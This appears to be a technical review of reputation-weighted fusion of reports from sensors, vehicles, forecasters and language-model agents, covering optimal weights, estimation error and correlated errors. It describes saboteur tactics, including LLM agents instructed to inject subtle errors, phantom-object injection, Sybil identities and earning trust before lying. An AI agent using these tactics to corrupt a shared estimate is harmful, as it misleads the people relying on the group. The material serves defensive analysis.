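# Weighting Shared Information by Reputation: Accuracy, Manipulation and Defences in Networks of Learning Agents

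## Reports, reputations and weights: the parts of the system

Reputation-weighted information sharing is a way for several agents to estimate the same thing together. The agents can be air-quality sensors, cars, computer programs or people. Each agent tells the others what it has found, and its reputation score determines how much that information counts in the shared estimate. Agents with better records get more weight. Online marketplaces such as eBay also use reputation scores, but to help buyers decide whom to deal with.

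Giving the most accurate agent extra weight improves the shared estimate as long as every agent is honest, but it also lets that agent do more harm if it sends false information.

### Once round the loop

A round begins when each agent observes something, usually with some error, and sends its peers a *report*. A report can be a number, a probability, an answer to a question, or the parameters of a model that the agent has trained. A central computer, or each agent for itself, then combines the reports into a single *fused estimate*. For numbers the simplest recipe is a weighted average:

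$$\hat{x} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s report, and $w_i$ is that agent's *trust weight*, the share its report receives. After each round, the group revises its opinion of each agent, and the next round starts with new weights.

Those weights come from reputations, which are easy to confuse with reliability. An agent's *reliability* is how accurate its reports are, which its peers cannot observe directly. Its *reputation* is their estimate of its reliability, based on its record or on what other peers say about it. A very reliable newcomer may have no reputation at all, and an agent whose sensor broke this morning keeps its good reputation until its peers notice. An agent's trust weight also depends on its peers' reputations. If weights are proportional to reputations, an agent with a score of 0.9 gets half the total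 weight beside one peer with the same score, and a tenth beside nine such peers.

In *MITRA*, a general model of trust and reputation systems, Staab and Muller (2010) divide the reputation side of the loop into four steps. An agent observes how a peer behaves, evaluates whether the behaviour counts for or against the peer, fuses many evaluations into a belief, and decides how far to rely on the peer. (Their "fusion" combines opinions about an agent, while a fused estimate combines reports about the world.) They caution that a reputation holds only for a particular context, as when people trust a doctor to treat an illness but not to fly a plane. They also caution that evaluations can overlap. If three peers praise an agent because they all watched the same good performance, counting the praise three times inflates the agent's reputation.

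### Three peers and a way to measure error

Suppose that peers A, B and C estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. Their errors are independent, so one peer's error doesn't help predict another's. The errors are also unbiased, meaning they average out to zero over many rounds. The variance of the errors (their average squared distance from the mean) is 1 for A and 4 for both B and C, so A is typically off by about 1, and B and C by about 2.

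In one round A might report 10.6, B 8.3 and C 12.1. Equal weights of one third give a fused estimate of 10.33. Weights of one half for A and one quarter each for B and C give 10.4, which is slightly worse, although they favour the better peer. One round is mostly luck. To compare weights fairly one has to look at the average over many rounds, and the usual yardstick is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth. With $\theta$ for the truth and $m$ for the long-run average of the estimate $x$, it splits into two parts:

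$$E[(x-\theta)^2] = \underbrace{E[(x-m)^2]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{(m-\theta)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

To see why, write the error $x-\theta$ as $(x-m)+(m-\theta)$ and square it. The cross term $2(m-\theta)(x-m)$ vanishes on average, because $x-m$ averages to zero.

Separating bias from scatter matters because independent scatter partly cancels when agents pool their reports, but a bias they all share does not. If A, B and C all read 2 too high, the fused estimate is also 2 too high on average for any weights that sum to one. Bias can also reverse the ranking of two agents. If only A reads 2 too high, its variance is still 1 but its mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5, worse than B's 4.

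If A lies by adding 3 to its report, the fused estimate rises by 1 when A's weight is one third and by 1.5 when it is one half. An agent's *influence* is how far the final estimate moves when the agent's report moves by one unit. In a single round of averaging with fixed weights, influence equals the trust weight.

### Sensors, vehicles and language models

Researchers have built this loop in different settings. For *QUIDS*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) put air sensors on 29 taxis in a large city for two months. Cheap ozone sensors drift, and the taxis had no reference instrument to check them against, so the method estimates pollution and sensor reliability together. It takes a weighted average of the readings, corrected for each sensor's estimated bias, as a provisional truth. It then measures each sensor's distance from that value, raises the weights of the closer sensors, and repeats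 until the estimate stops changing. A sensor's raw weight is minus the natural logarithm of its share of the group's total squared discrepancy, so a sensor with 10% of the discrepancy gets 2.3 and one with 40% gets 0.9.

Zhou and colleagues simulated 200 taxis in their tests and took the sensor errors from published calibration data. Errors in the reconstructed pollution maps fell by 39% to 74%, depending on the reconstruction method. Their system also pays drivers to visit districts with little coverage, so the reduction can't be attributed to the weights alone.

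Road vehicles share what they detect because a car at a junction cannot see past the lorry in front of it, while a sensor on a pole can. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, simulated groups of four agents, a mix of cars and roadside sensors, that send a central computer lists of the objects they are tracking. The computer also receives an estimate of what each agent can see, given what blocks its view. An agent loses trust if it reports an object that others with a clear view of the spot do not see, or if it misses one that it should have seen. The computer then gives less weight to a distrusted agent's measurements and flags objects with low trust.

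In a driving simulator, this defence removed 94% of the tracking error that one agent added by injecting stationary phantom objects. When two of the four agents injected moving phantoms, it reduced the average error by 76%. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that attackers who agree on the same phantom would be harder to catch.

With language models the reports are answers to a question. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave each of five agents a starting score of 0.5. A coordinating model merges the answers with the scores in view, and a separate judge model grades the merged answer between −1 and 1. The judge also estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update is

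$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} \times (1 + \eta \, c \, r)$$

where $r$ is the grade, $c$ the agent's contribution and $\eta$ a learning rate. With $\eta = 0.2$, an agent that contributed half of an answer graded −1 drops from 0.5 to 0.45.

Three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. On a set of school mathematics problems, agents built on the small model Qwen2.5 7B reached 75.5% accuracy with the scores and 65% without them. But in one configuration, the scores lowered accuracy on open-ended research questions by 7 points.

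### Why a report can be wrong

Suppose A, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, reports 13. If its errors follow a bell curve, noise alone produces a miss that large about once in 370 rounds. A stuck instrument or a lie could also produce it. The right response depends on the cause, even though the reported number is the same.

*Honest error* comes from noise or lack of skill, with no intention to mislead. B's report of 8.3 was an honest error. The remedy is to weight B's reports by its accuracy rather than reject them as hostile, because a noisy report still carries information.

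*Random faults* are harder because reliability changes while the reputation lags behind. *State Space Model based Trust Evaluation over Wireless Sensor Networks* (2016) describes a simulation of ten temperature sensors in a place at about 20 degrees Celsius. Seven work throughout. One drifts up to 40 degrees over about twenty time steps and then drifts back, one sends random values between 0 and 100, and one stops reporting halfway through. The random sender is easy to spot from its readings. The drifting sensor has thirty good steps on record before it starts to drift, so its reputation would stay high for some time if it were a plain average of the whole record. Systems therefore need methods that detect change and give less weight to old evidence. They also need to check reports before averaging them because, as *Reputation-based framework for high integrity sensor networks* (2008) points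 out, corrupted measurements easily shift a fused result, and the problem is no longer visible in that result.

*Deliberate sabotage* comes from an agent that wants the fused estimate to be wrong. Unlike a faulty agent, a saboteur can choose the size, direction and timing of its errors, keep them plausible, and behave well at first to earn weight. Cryptography is not enough to stop this, because a valid key proves who sent a message but not that the message is true, and the attackers that Hallyburton and Pajic consider are insiders with valid keys. The defence is to limit how far any one participant can move the result, whatever its record.

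A *self-interested* agent does not care whether the estimate is wrong, and misreports when it gains by doing so. It may inflate its own reputation or that of an acquaintance, which Staab and Muller call "misleading propaganda", or run down a competitor, which they call "defamation". It can also mislead by leaving things out. Rewards can change its behaviour, unlike a committed saboteur's, so the natural defence is a rule that makes honesty its most rewarding option.

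Distributed computing has standard terms for this last contrast. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes "Byzantine" nodes, which deviate arbitrarily because they are broken, misconfigured or malicious, from "rational" nodes, which deviate to increase their own benefit. The Byzantine category deliberately covers both faults and sabotage, because a system that withstands arbitrary behaviour can work without identifying the cause. The drawback is that such a system must guard against every node, including those that are merely noisy.

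Self-interested agents may also withhold information. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014), in *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, studied agents that estimate the same quantity but lose some utility each time they share. If agents keep no record of one another's conduct, each does best by withholding, whatever the other does, even where both would gain from sharing. Yu and colleagues propose a reputation score that tracks how often a neighbour has shared, with recent conduct counting most. A neighbour that shares often would score well even if its instrument were poor, so the score can encourage agents to keep sharing, but it would be a mistake to use it as an accuracy weight.

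### Three conditions that change the answer

How a system can judge reliability depends on whether it gets *outcome feedback*, meaning that the group later learns the true answer and can score the reports against it. A weather forecaster gets this feedback the next day. The taxi sensors and the simulated vehicles never get it, so both systems infer reliability from agreement among peers. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same lack of feedback in language models that debate a question, where the group sees its joint answer but not how good each agent's contribution was. The system scores each answer by its agreement with the others and by the verdict of a small checking model. It updates the agents' records only after it has settled the joint answer.

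Agreement among peers is a weaker guide than the truth, because peers can agree on a mistake. The taxi method requires the estimated biases of all the sensors to sum to zero, so it could not detect the error if every sensor read low by the same amount.

Reputation also depends on a name staying attached to the same participant, so it matters whether new identities are hard to create. Suppose the group weights all names equally and C quietly registers nine more. C now controls ten of the twelve names, and so ten twelfths of the total weight. Such extra names are called *Sybil identities*, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

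When new names are easy to get, an agent can also drop a bad record and return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that a good deal of cooperation can survive this if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned a reputation. Honest newcomers must accept this treatment too. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents keep persistent identities and that a registry shows which agents run on the same underlying model.

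Finally, *sharing can happen once or repeatedly* within a single task, apart from the repetition across tasks that builds up a record. With one exchange, each report enters the fused estimate once. In a debate, agents read one another's answers, revise their own and share again, sometimes for several rounds. The learners in Yu and colleagues' work do something similar with numbers. Whenever two of them meet and both agree to share, each replaces its estimate with a blend of its own and its partner's. With repeated sharing, a report reaches agents through other agents as well as directly, so an agent's influence depends on who listens to whom as well as on the weight each peer gives it.

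The three-peer example starts in the easiest setting, where A, B and C are separate participants who report honestly and share once, and everyone already knows the variances 1, 4 and 4.

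## How weighting changes the accuracy of a fused estimate

When reports are honest and unbiased, the fused estimate is unbiased too, and its mean squared error is simply its variance. If the errors are also independent, that variance is

$$V = w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2\sigma_n^2$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of agent $i$'s errors. The weights enter as squares because halving an error divides its variance by four. The best weights are the ones that sum to one and make $V$ as small as possible.

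### Inverse-variance weights

Suppose the group moves a tiny amount of weight, $\varepsilon$, from peer $j$ to peer $i$. The variance $V$ then changes by about $2\varepsilon(w_i\sigma_i^2 - w_j\sigma_j^2)$. As long as the product $w\sigma^2$ differs between two peers, the group can lower $V$ by moving weight to the peer with the smaller product. No improvement is left once the product is the same for everyone, so each weight must be proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$:

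$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}, \qquad V_{\min} = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

Statisticians call $1/\sigma^2$ the *precision* of a report, and the precisions of independent reports add up. A has a precision of 1, and B and C have 1/4 each, for a total of 1.5. The best weights are proportional to precision, so A gets 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each, and the fused estimate has a variance of 1/1.5 = 0.667. Equal weights give a variance of (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1.0, the same as using A alone. With the best weights, adding B and C reduces the error variance by a third compared with using A alone, even though each has four times A's variance.

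The same weights make the group more vulnerable to A. If A adds 3 to its report, the fused estimate moves by 2 with the best weights and by 1 with equal weights. The mean squared error is then 0.667 + 2² = 4.67 with the best weights and 1 + 1² = 2 with equal weights.

If A shifts its reports by a constant amount of size $d$, the error is $2/3 + 4d^2/9$ with inverse-variance weights and $1 + d^2/9$ with the other weights. These are equal when $d = 1$, so the inverse-variance weights give the smaller error only while the shift is smaller than A's own typical error. If A instead adds 3 in only some rounds, they give the smaller error as long as it does so in fewer than one round in nine.

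### Log-odds weights for yes-or-no questions

When a group decides a yes-or-no question by weighted vote, an agent's reliability is the probability $p$ that it answers correctly. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights, assuming that the agents' errors are independent and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand.

The derivation, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives for groups of language models, compares how well each answer explains the votes. A "yes" from an agent with reliability $p$ is $p/(1-p)$ times as probable if the truth is yes as it is if the truth is no. For independent votes these ratios multiply. The group should therefore answer yes if the product of the ratios of the yes-voters is larger than the product for the no-voters. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so this is a weighted vote with weights

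$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

which are the *log-odds* of each agent being right.

Take three voters with reliabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Their weights are 0.41, 0.41 and 2.20, so the third voter outweighs the other two together and the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right when at least two voters are right:

$$0.6 \cdot 0.6 + 2 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.9 = 0.792$$

The extra accuracy comes with the same drawback as before. If the third voter starts voting against its own belief, both its vote and the weighted group's decision are right only 10% of the time, compared with 40.8% for a simple majority.

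An agent with reliability 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so the group counts its vote in reverse. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, advise ignoring such agents instead. An attacker that knows the group will reverse its vote can vote for the right answer, and the group will count that as a vote for the wrong one.

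Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, worked out how quickly the probability of a wrong decision falls as such a group grows. With known reliabilities, it is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of $(p_i - \tfrac12)\,w_i$ over all voters. For the three voters, $\Phi$ is 0.96 and the bound is 62%, which is too loose to be useful because the true probability is 10%. The bound becomes informative in larger groups. For thirty voters, ten with reliability 0.9 and twenty with 0.6, it is 0.8%.

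Weighting helps more when the voters differ more in accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, compares exponential bounds of this kind for $K$ independent judges that are all only slightly better than chance. Replacing a simple majority with log-odds weights raises the exponent by about $2K$ times the variance of the judges' accuracies, so the gain is zero if all the judges are equally accurate.

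*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) applies the rule to questions with more than two possible answers. If there are $m$ wrong answers, and an agent that errs is equally likely to pick any of them, its weight is $\ln\frac{m\,p}{1-p}$. With four options, a model that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight, 0.69, because it does better than the 25% expected from guessing. The formula depends on the assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely, which language models often violate, as the evidence on shared errors below shows.

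### What wrong weights cost

So far the group has known everyone's reliability. If it uses weights $w_i$ where the best ones are $w_i^*$, the variance of a fused number rises by

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

This follows from writing $w_i$ as $w_i^* + (w_i - w_i^*)$ in the formula for $V$. Since $w_i^*\sigma_i^2$ is the same for every agent, the cross term is a multiple of $\sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)$, which is zero because both sets of weights add up to one.

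The added variance grows with the square of the error in the weights, so small errors do little harm and large ones do much more. If the group thinks A's variance is 2 when it is really 1, it gives A a weight of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each, and the variance of the fused estimate is 0.75 instead of 0.667. If the group mixes up A and B and gives B the weight of 2/3, the variance is 1.92, almost twice what equal weights would give.

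A compromise is also attractive because the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the distance from the best weights. Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are halfway between equal weights and the best ones, yet they keep three quarters of the gain in accuracy. If A adds 3 to its report, they give a mean squared error of 3.0, compared with 4.67 for the weights that are best when A reports honestly.

In a vote, by contrast, a change in weights has no effect until it changes which voters can outvote which. In the three-voter example, the group is right 90% of the time as long as it believes that the third voter's reliability is above 0.69. Just below that value, the other two voters together outweigh the third, and accuracy drops to 79.2%. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the group is mistaken about two voters at once. If it believes that the reliabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, the weights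 are 1.39, 0.41 and 1.39. Any two voters can then outvote the remaining one, so the vote is again a simple majority and accuracy is 79.2%. The group would expect 83.2% based on its mistaken beliefs.

In numerical examples with four voters, Bai and colleagues found that overestimating a voter tends to do more harm than underestimating it. They reason that a voter with a high trust value sways many decisions, whereas one with a low value matters only when the vote is close.

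Errors in the weights also do less damage if they affect all the experts in a similar way. In *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) consider five experts with reliabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A judge who never learns the true answers scores each expert by how often the two of them agree. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the best expert's reliability appears to be 0.58, and the resulting weights are 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. These weights are all far too small, but only the ratios between them affect a vote. The ratios are close enough to the correct ones that accuracy is 89.8%, against 90% with the correct weights and 82% with equal ones.

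Abramowitz and Mattei also proved that a group of judges can get the weights exactly right even when no single judge does. The group averages the judges' log-odds scores for each expert, and the result is correct if the geometric mean of the odds they assign is correct. One judge with an extreme opinion can dominate this average. Giving every judge the same total number of points prevents this, and in simulations with ten judges it reduced accuracy very little.

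### Weights from a limited record

In practice a group has to estimate each voter's reliability from a record, such as $k$ right answers out of $m$. If it puts $k/m$ directly into the log-odds formula, a voter with five right answers out of five gets an infinite weight, and the group always follows that voter.

Berend and Kontorovich compared this plug-in rule with two alternatives. A cautious rule uses $k/m - \tfrac12$ as the weight. It works even if each voter has answered only one scored question, but it gives an outstanding voter much less dominance than the log-odds would. A Bayesian rule starts from an assumption about how reliabilities are distributed among voters before anyone has a record. If all reliabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common, the weight is

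$$w_i = \ln\frac{k_i + 1}{m_i - k_i + 1}$$

and five right answers out of five give a weight of 1.79. This rule is provably the best one when the starting assumption is true, although Berend and Kontorovich could not calculate how often it errs. Without such an assumption, no rule is best for every possible set of reliabilities.

They tested the rules on simulated groups of five. In one experiment, they chose reliabilities for which the cautious rule falls as far behind the ideal weights as possible. The plug-in rule was the least accurate of the three when records were very short, but it overtook both alternatives once each voter had about 13 scored answers. In another experiment, they drew the reliabilities at random, and the plug-in rule needed about 60 answers per voter to overtake the cautious one. The Bayesian rule was the most accurate throughout this second experiment because its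 starting assumption was exactly right.

Guaranteeing that weights are accurate takes a far longer record than achieving good average performance. Under Berend and Kontorovich's condition, a group needs about 4,900 scored answers from the best voter to be 95% sure that all three weights in the earlier example are within 0.5 of their true values. The number is high because a voter with reliability 0.9 makes few mistakes, and its log-odds depend heavily on how often it makes them. The theory also requires the answers to be independent and each voter's reliability to stay constant.

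Bai and colleagues asked what happens when trust values are wrong individually but right on average. They call a method unbiased if the voters it assigns a given trust value, say 0.7, have an average true reliability of 0.7. Raw records are biased in this sense. Voters with five right answers out of five have an average reliability below 100%, since some of them were lucky. If all reliabilities are equally common at the start, the average for these voters is 6/7, and the log-odds of 6/7 is the Bayesian weight of 1.79.

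Bai and colleagues proved that when trust values are unbiased, the accuracy a group calculates from them equals the accuracy it gets on average. For a fixed set of weights, the probability of a correct decision increases linearly with each voter's reliability, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. They also proved an upper bound on the accuracy the group loses by not knowing the true reliabilities. Suppose the trust values are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, each within 0.05 of the true reliability. The bound on the loss is 3.4 percentage points, but the actual loss is zero because the third voter outweighs the other two combined anywhere within those ranges.

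These results assume that voters err independently and that their reliabilities vary independently around the trust values. If an agent earns a trust value of 0.9 and then starts to lie, that value is no longer an unbiased estimate of its reliability, and the results no longer apply.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have compared weighting methods on real forecasts since 1969, when Bates and Granger proposed weighting forecasts by their past errors. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field in *Forecast combinations* and found that, contrary to theory, plain averages often beat more elaborate weights. Stock and Watson had named this pattern the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

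In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) combined forecasts of inflation, economic growth and unemployment from 13 or 14 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 1990. Weights from a regression of the outcomes on the forecasts, which tries to find the best possible mix, gave mean squared errors 1.64 to 2.17 times those of a plain average. The regression started with only about 22 quarters of data from which to estimate more than a dozen weights. Inverse-error weights, which are based on each forecaster's error separately, gave mean squared errors 0.95 to 1.00 times those of the plain average.

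The penalty formula shows how this can happen. Equal weights have a fixed penalty, which is 0.333 for A, B and C, while the penalty for estimated weights depends on how badly the group estimates them. When peers are similarly accurate, estimated weights have little room to improve on equal ones. If A's variance were 3 instead of 1, the best weights would give a variance of 1.20 and equal weights 1.22, and a small estimation error would cancel the difference.

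Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different expectations and remedies:

| Proposed cause | What one would then expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of the weights are too noisy | Equal weights lose their lead as records grow longer | Estimate fewer quantities, or pull the weights towards equality |
| The best weights are almost equal | Little difference between methods, even with long records | Use equal weights |
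| Reliabilities change over time | Recent records give better weights than full ones | Discount old evidence |
| Someone has already screened out poor forecasters | Equal weights do badly once weak forecasters join | Screen carefully, or use weights |
| Tests of accuracy are too weak | No clear winner, even when the best weights are unequal | Test on many more forecasts |
| Researchers publish the surprising cases | Equal weights look better in print than in use | Report every comparison |

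Noisy estimation of the weights is the oldest explanation. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported it with simulations and a re-examination of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. In their main case the best weights are equal, so estimating them can only add error. *The Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2014) shows that the usual proof that "optimal" weights are optimal treats them as fixed numbers. When they are treated as estimates, the combined forecast can be biased even if every individual forecast is unbiased, and its variance is larger.

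Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle more to the tests. In one simulation, the best combination gave one of two forecasts a weight of 0.25. A standard test comparing it with equal weights detected its advantage less than half the time in samples of under 1,000 observations. Frazier and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the forecasting models is large enough to hide the effect of the weights. They propose fitting the models and the weights in a single step, which removed the puzzle in an example with stock returns. A network of separate agents can rarely do this, because whoever sets the weights usually has no control over how each agent forms its report.

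The two accounts are probably compatible, because Frazier and colleagues analyse what happens as samples become large, whereas Smith and Wallis explain what goes wrong with short records. Weak tests can explain why researchers see no difference between methods. In the forecasters' survey, however, regression weights had about twice the error of a plain average, which estimation noise can explain but weak tests can't.

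Qian and colleagues also simulated a series that followed three rules in turn, each for 50 steps. Inverse-error weights did 0.5% worse than equal weights when calculated from the full record, but 2% better when calculated from only the latest 20 steps. Regression weights did 2.6% worse than equal weights with the full record and 64% worse with the shorter one. Old evidence becomes misleading when conditions change, but discarding it leaves less data, which most harms methods that estimate many quantities.

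Equal weights do badly when some peers are much worse than others. If C's variance were 100 instead of 4, equal weights would give a variance of 11.7, while the best weights would give 0.79. Professional forecasters have already filtered out their own worst ideas, but an open network of agents has no such filter. Equal weights also do poorly when one peer has all the useful information. Matching the best single peer is then a sensible goal, and learning to do so adds much less error than learning the best mix. Qian and colleagues cite results that put this added error at order $\log(K)/T$ for the best of $K$ peers over $T$ rounds, and $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ for the best mix. With 10 peers and 1,000 rounds, the second expression is about 20 times the first, ignoring constants.

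A group that does not know its situation can hedge between the plain average and more elaborate combinations. Qian and colleagues do this by giving more weight to whichever has done best so far. On the survey data, their method's error was between 0.90 and 1.03 times that of the plain average. *The Simulacrum* (2026) instead trains a neural network on artificial series whose correct weights are known, so that the network can estimate the weights for a new series directly.

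*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that equal performance is a plausible default assumption for groups with little evidence. Reputation weights should then start equal and change only as evidence accumulates, which also limits the influence of a peer whose good record is short.

### Shared errors and double counting

Suppose C has no instrument and repeats B's report. The weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 now give B's single observation a total weight of 1/3, and the variance is 4/9 + 4/9 = 0.889. The inverse-variance formula still gives 0.667, so the group is less accurate than before and overconfident. If it knew about the copying, it would give A a weight of 0.8 and B's observation a weight of 0.2, for a variance of 0.8. Equal weights do much worse, because B's observation gets two thirds of the total weight and the variance rises to 1.89.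 Qian and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulations, where adding a duplicate forecast made the plain average less accurate.

Votes have the same problem, because the log-odds formula treats copies of one opinion as independent opinions. Suppose that one of the two voters with reliability 0.6 in the three-voter example votes under seven names. Those names have a combined weight of about 2.8, while the other two voters have about 2.6 between them. The seven names therefore decide every vote, and the group's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%.

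Errors can also be partly shared. The variance of the fused estimate then includes a term $2w_iw_jc_{ij}$ for each pair of peers, where the *covariance* $c_{ij}$ measures how far their errors move together. If $n$ peers all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, a plain average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding more peers shrinks only the second part of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5 between peers, the fused estimate has at least half the variance of a single peer's estimate, however many peers contribute, and ten peers reduce the variance less than two independent peers would.

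If the group knows all the covariances, it can calculate the best weights. With $\Sigma$ for the table of variances and covariances and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, Wang and colleagues give them as

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

If only A and B are fused, with variances of 1 and 4 and an error correlation of 0.5, the best weights are 1 for A and 0 for B, so B adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 4/3 and −1/3, and the variance of the fused estimate falls to 0.8. B's weight is negative because B tends to make A's errors in exaggerated form, so subtracting a little of B's report cancels part of A's error. But when A's report changes, the fused estimate now moves by a third more than the report does.

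These weights are risky if the assumed correlation is wrong. If the errors are independent, weights of 4/3 and −1/3 give a variance of 2.22, against 0.8 for the ordinary inverse-variance weights. If the correlation is 0.8, ignoring it gives a variance of 1.31. Ignoring the correlation is therefore the safer mistake here. Early comparisons that Wang and colleagues review found that forecasters usually did better by leaving correlations out, and Smith and Wallis's simulations support the same advice. The advice suits moderate correlations that are hard to estimate, but not plain copying, which the group should remove if it can find it.

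Language models share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The paper attributes the vote's shortfall to the models failing together, but part of it may simply come from giving weak and strong models equal weight. Still, reliability weights alone cannot correct shared misconceptions, and groups whose agents all run on the same model need further safeguards.

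Double counting can also happen when nobody copies on purpose. For example, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a text on robot navigation, notes that two robots may rely on the same map, or one robot's estimate may already contain measurements from the other. The text recommends sending only what is new in each measurement, where possible, instead of a complete estimate, and checking whether errors are as small as the stated variances imply. In the example where C copies B, squared errors would average 1.33 times the stated variance, which would suggest that the group has overlooked a dependence.

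If the group knows what information its members have in common, it can subtract the overlap. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the *information matrix filter*, which does this. Suppose two robots start from the same map with variance 4, and each adds an independent measurement with variance 4. Each robot's estimate then has a precision (the inverse of variance) of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Adding the two precisions gives 1, but this counts the map twice. Subtracting the map's precision once leaves 3/4, so the correct variance is 1.33 instead of 1.

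Often nobody knows how much two estimates overlap. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the extreme case of two identical estimates with variance 1. Treating them as independent gives a variance of 0.5, although the second one adds no information. *Covariance intersection* avoids this by averaging the precisions instead of adding them:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

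Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the variances of the two estimates, or their covariance matrices if the estimates have several components, and the group chooses $\omega$. For the two identical estimates, the fused variance is 1 for any $\omega$. If the stated variances of the individual estimates are correct, the true variance of the fused estimate never exceeds its stated variance, however strongly the errors depend on each other.

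For single numbers, this caution removes any gain from fusion. With variances of 1 and 4, the lowest variance comes from $\omega = 1$, which means using A and ignoring B. The method is more useful when peers are accurate about different things. Suppose one robot locates an object with variance 1 from north to south and 4 from east to west, and another does the reverse. With $\omega = 1/2$, the fused position has a stated variance of 1.6 in each direction. This is twice the 0.8 that independent errors would justify, because the method allows for unknown correlation between the robots' errors.

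Groups often know only part of how their errors are correlated, for instance that the errors have a common source but not how strong it is. In *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, Ajgl and Straka (2024) consider the theory mature for groups that know nothing about the correlation, and describe partial knowledge as an active area of research. They study the case where an unknown source of noise affects both estimates.

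## Estimating a peer's reliability from its record

A group that learns the actual outcomes can estimate a peer's reliability by counting how often the peer was right. If the group doesn't learn them, it has to judge the peer against some substitute for the truth, and a bad substitute can make the most reliable peer look like the least reliable.

### Counting good and bad reports

Suppose outcome feedback lets the group mark each report as good or bad. For a number, "good" might mean within some tolerance of the truth. After $r$ good and $s$ bad reports, a peer's *Beta reputation score* is

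$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed this score for online marketplaces in *The Beta Reputation System*. The derivation treats the peer's reliability $p$ as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at first. Each good report multiplies the plausibility of a given $p$ by $p$, and each bad one by $1-p$. After $r$ good reports and $s$ bad ones, the plausibility is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$. This is a *Beta distribution*, and the score is its mean. A newcomer scores 0.5, and a peer with seven good reports and one bad one scores 0.8. The log-odds of the score, $\ln\frac{r+1}{s+1}$, are the Bayesian voting weight described earlier.

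The distribution also shows how certain the score is. A peer with one good report out of two scores 0.5, and so does a peer with 100 out of 200, but the standard deviation is 0.22 for the first and 0.035 for the second.

Jøsang and Ismail also allow partial credit, such as half a good report and half a bad one, and let feedback on valuable transactions count for more. This weighting makes it harder to build a reputation on trivial matters and then exploit it on an important one. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and by rating each other favourably.

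### Forgetting old evidence

The Beta score assumes that a peer's reliability never changes. Suppose a peer reports well 50 times and then lies every time. After $n$ lies its score is $51/(52+n)$, which falls to 0.5 only after 50 lies. Its log-odds weight stays positive until then, so its lies still count in the vote. After 500 good reports, the same fall would take 500 lies.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a *forgetting factor* $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new report, the group multiplies both old counts by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the 50 good reports count as only 9.95, which gives a score of 0.92. The score falls to 0.53 after six lies and 0.48 after seven. A longer good record hardly helps the liar, because the counts cannot total more than $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is ten here.

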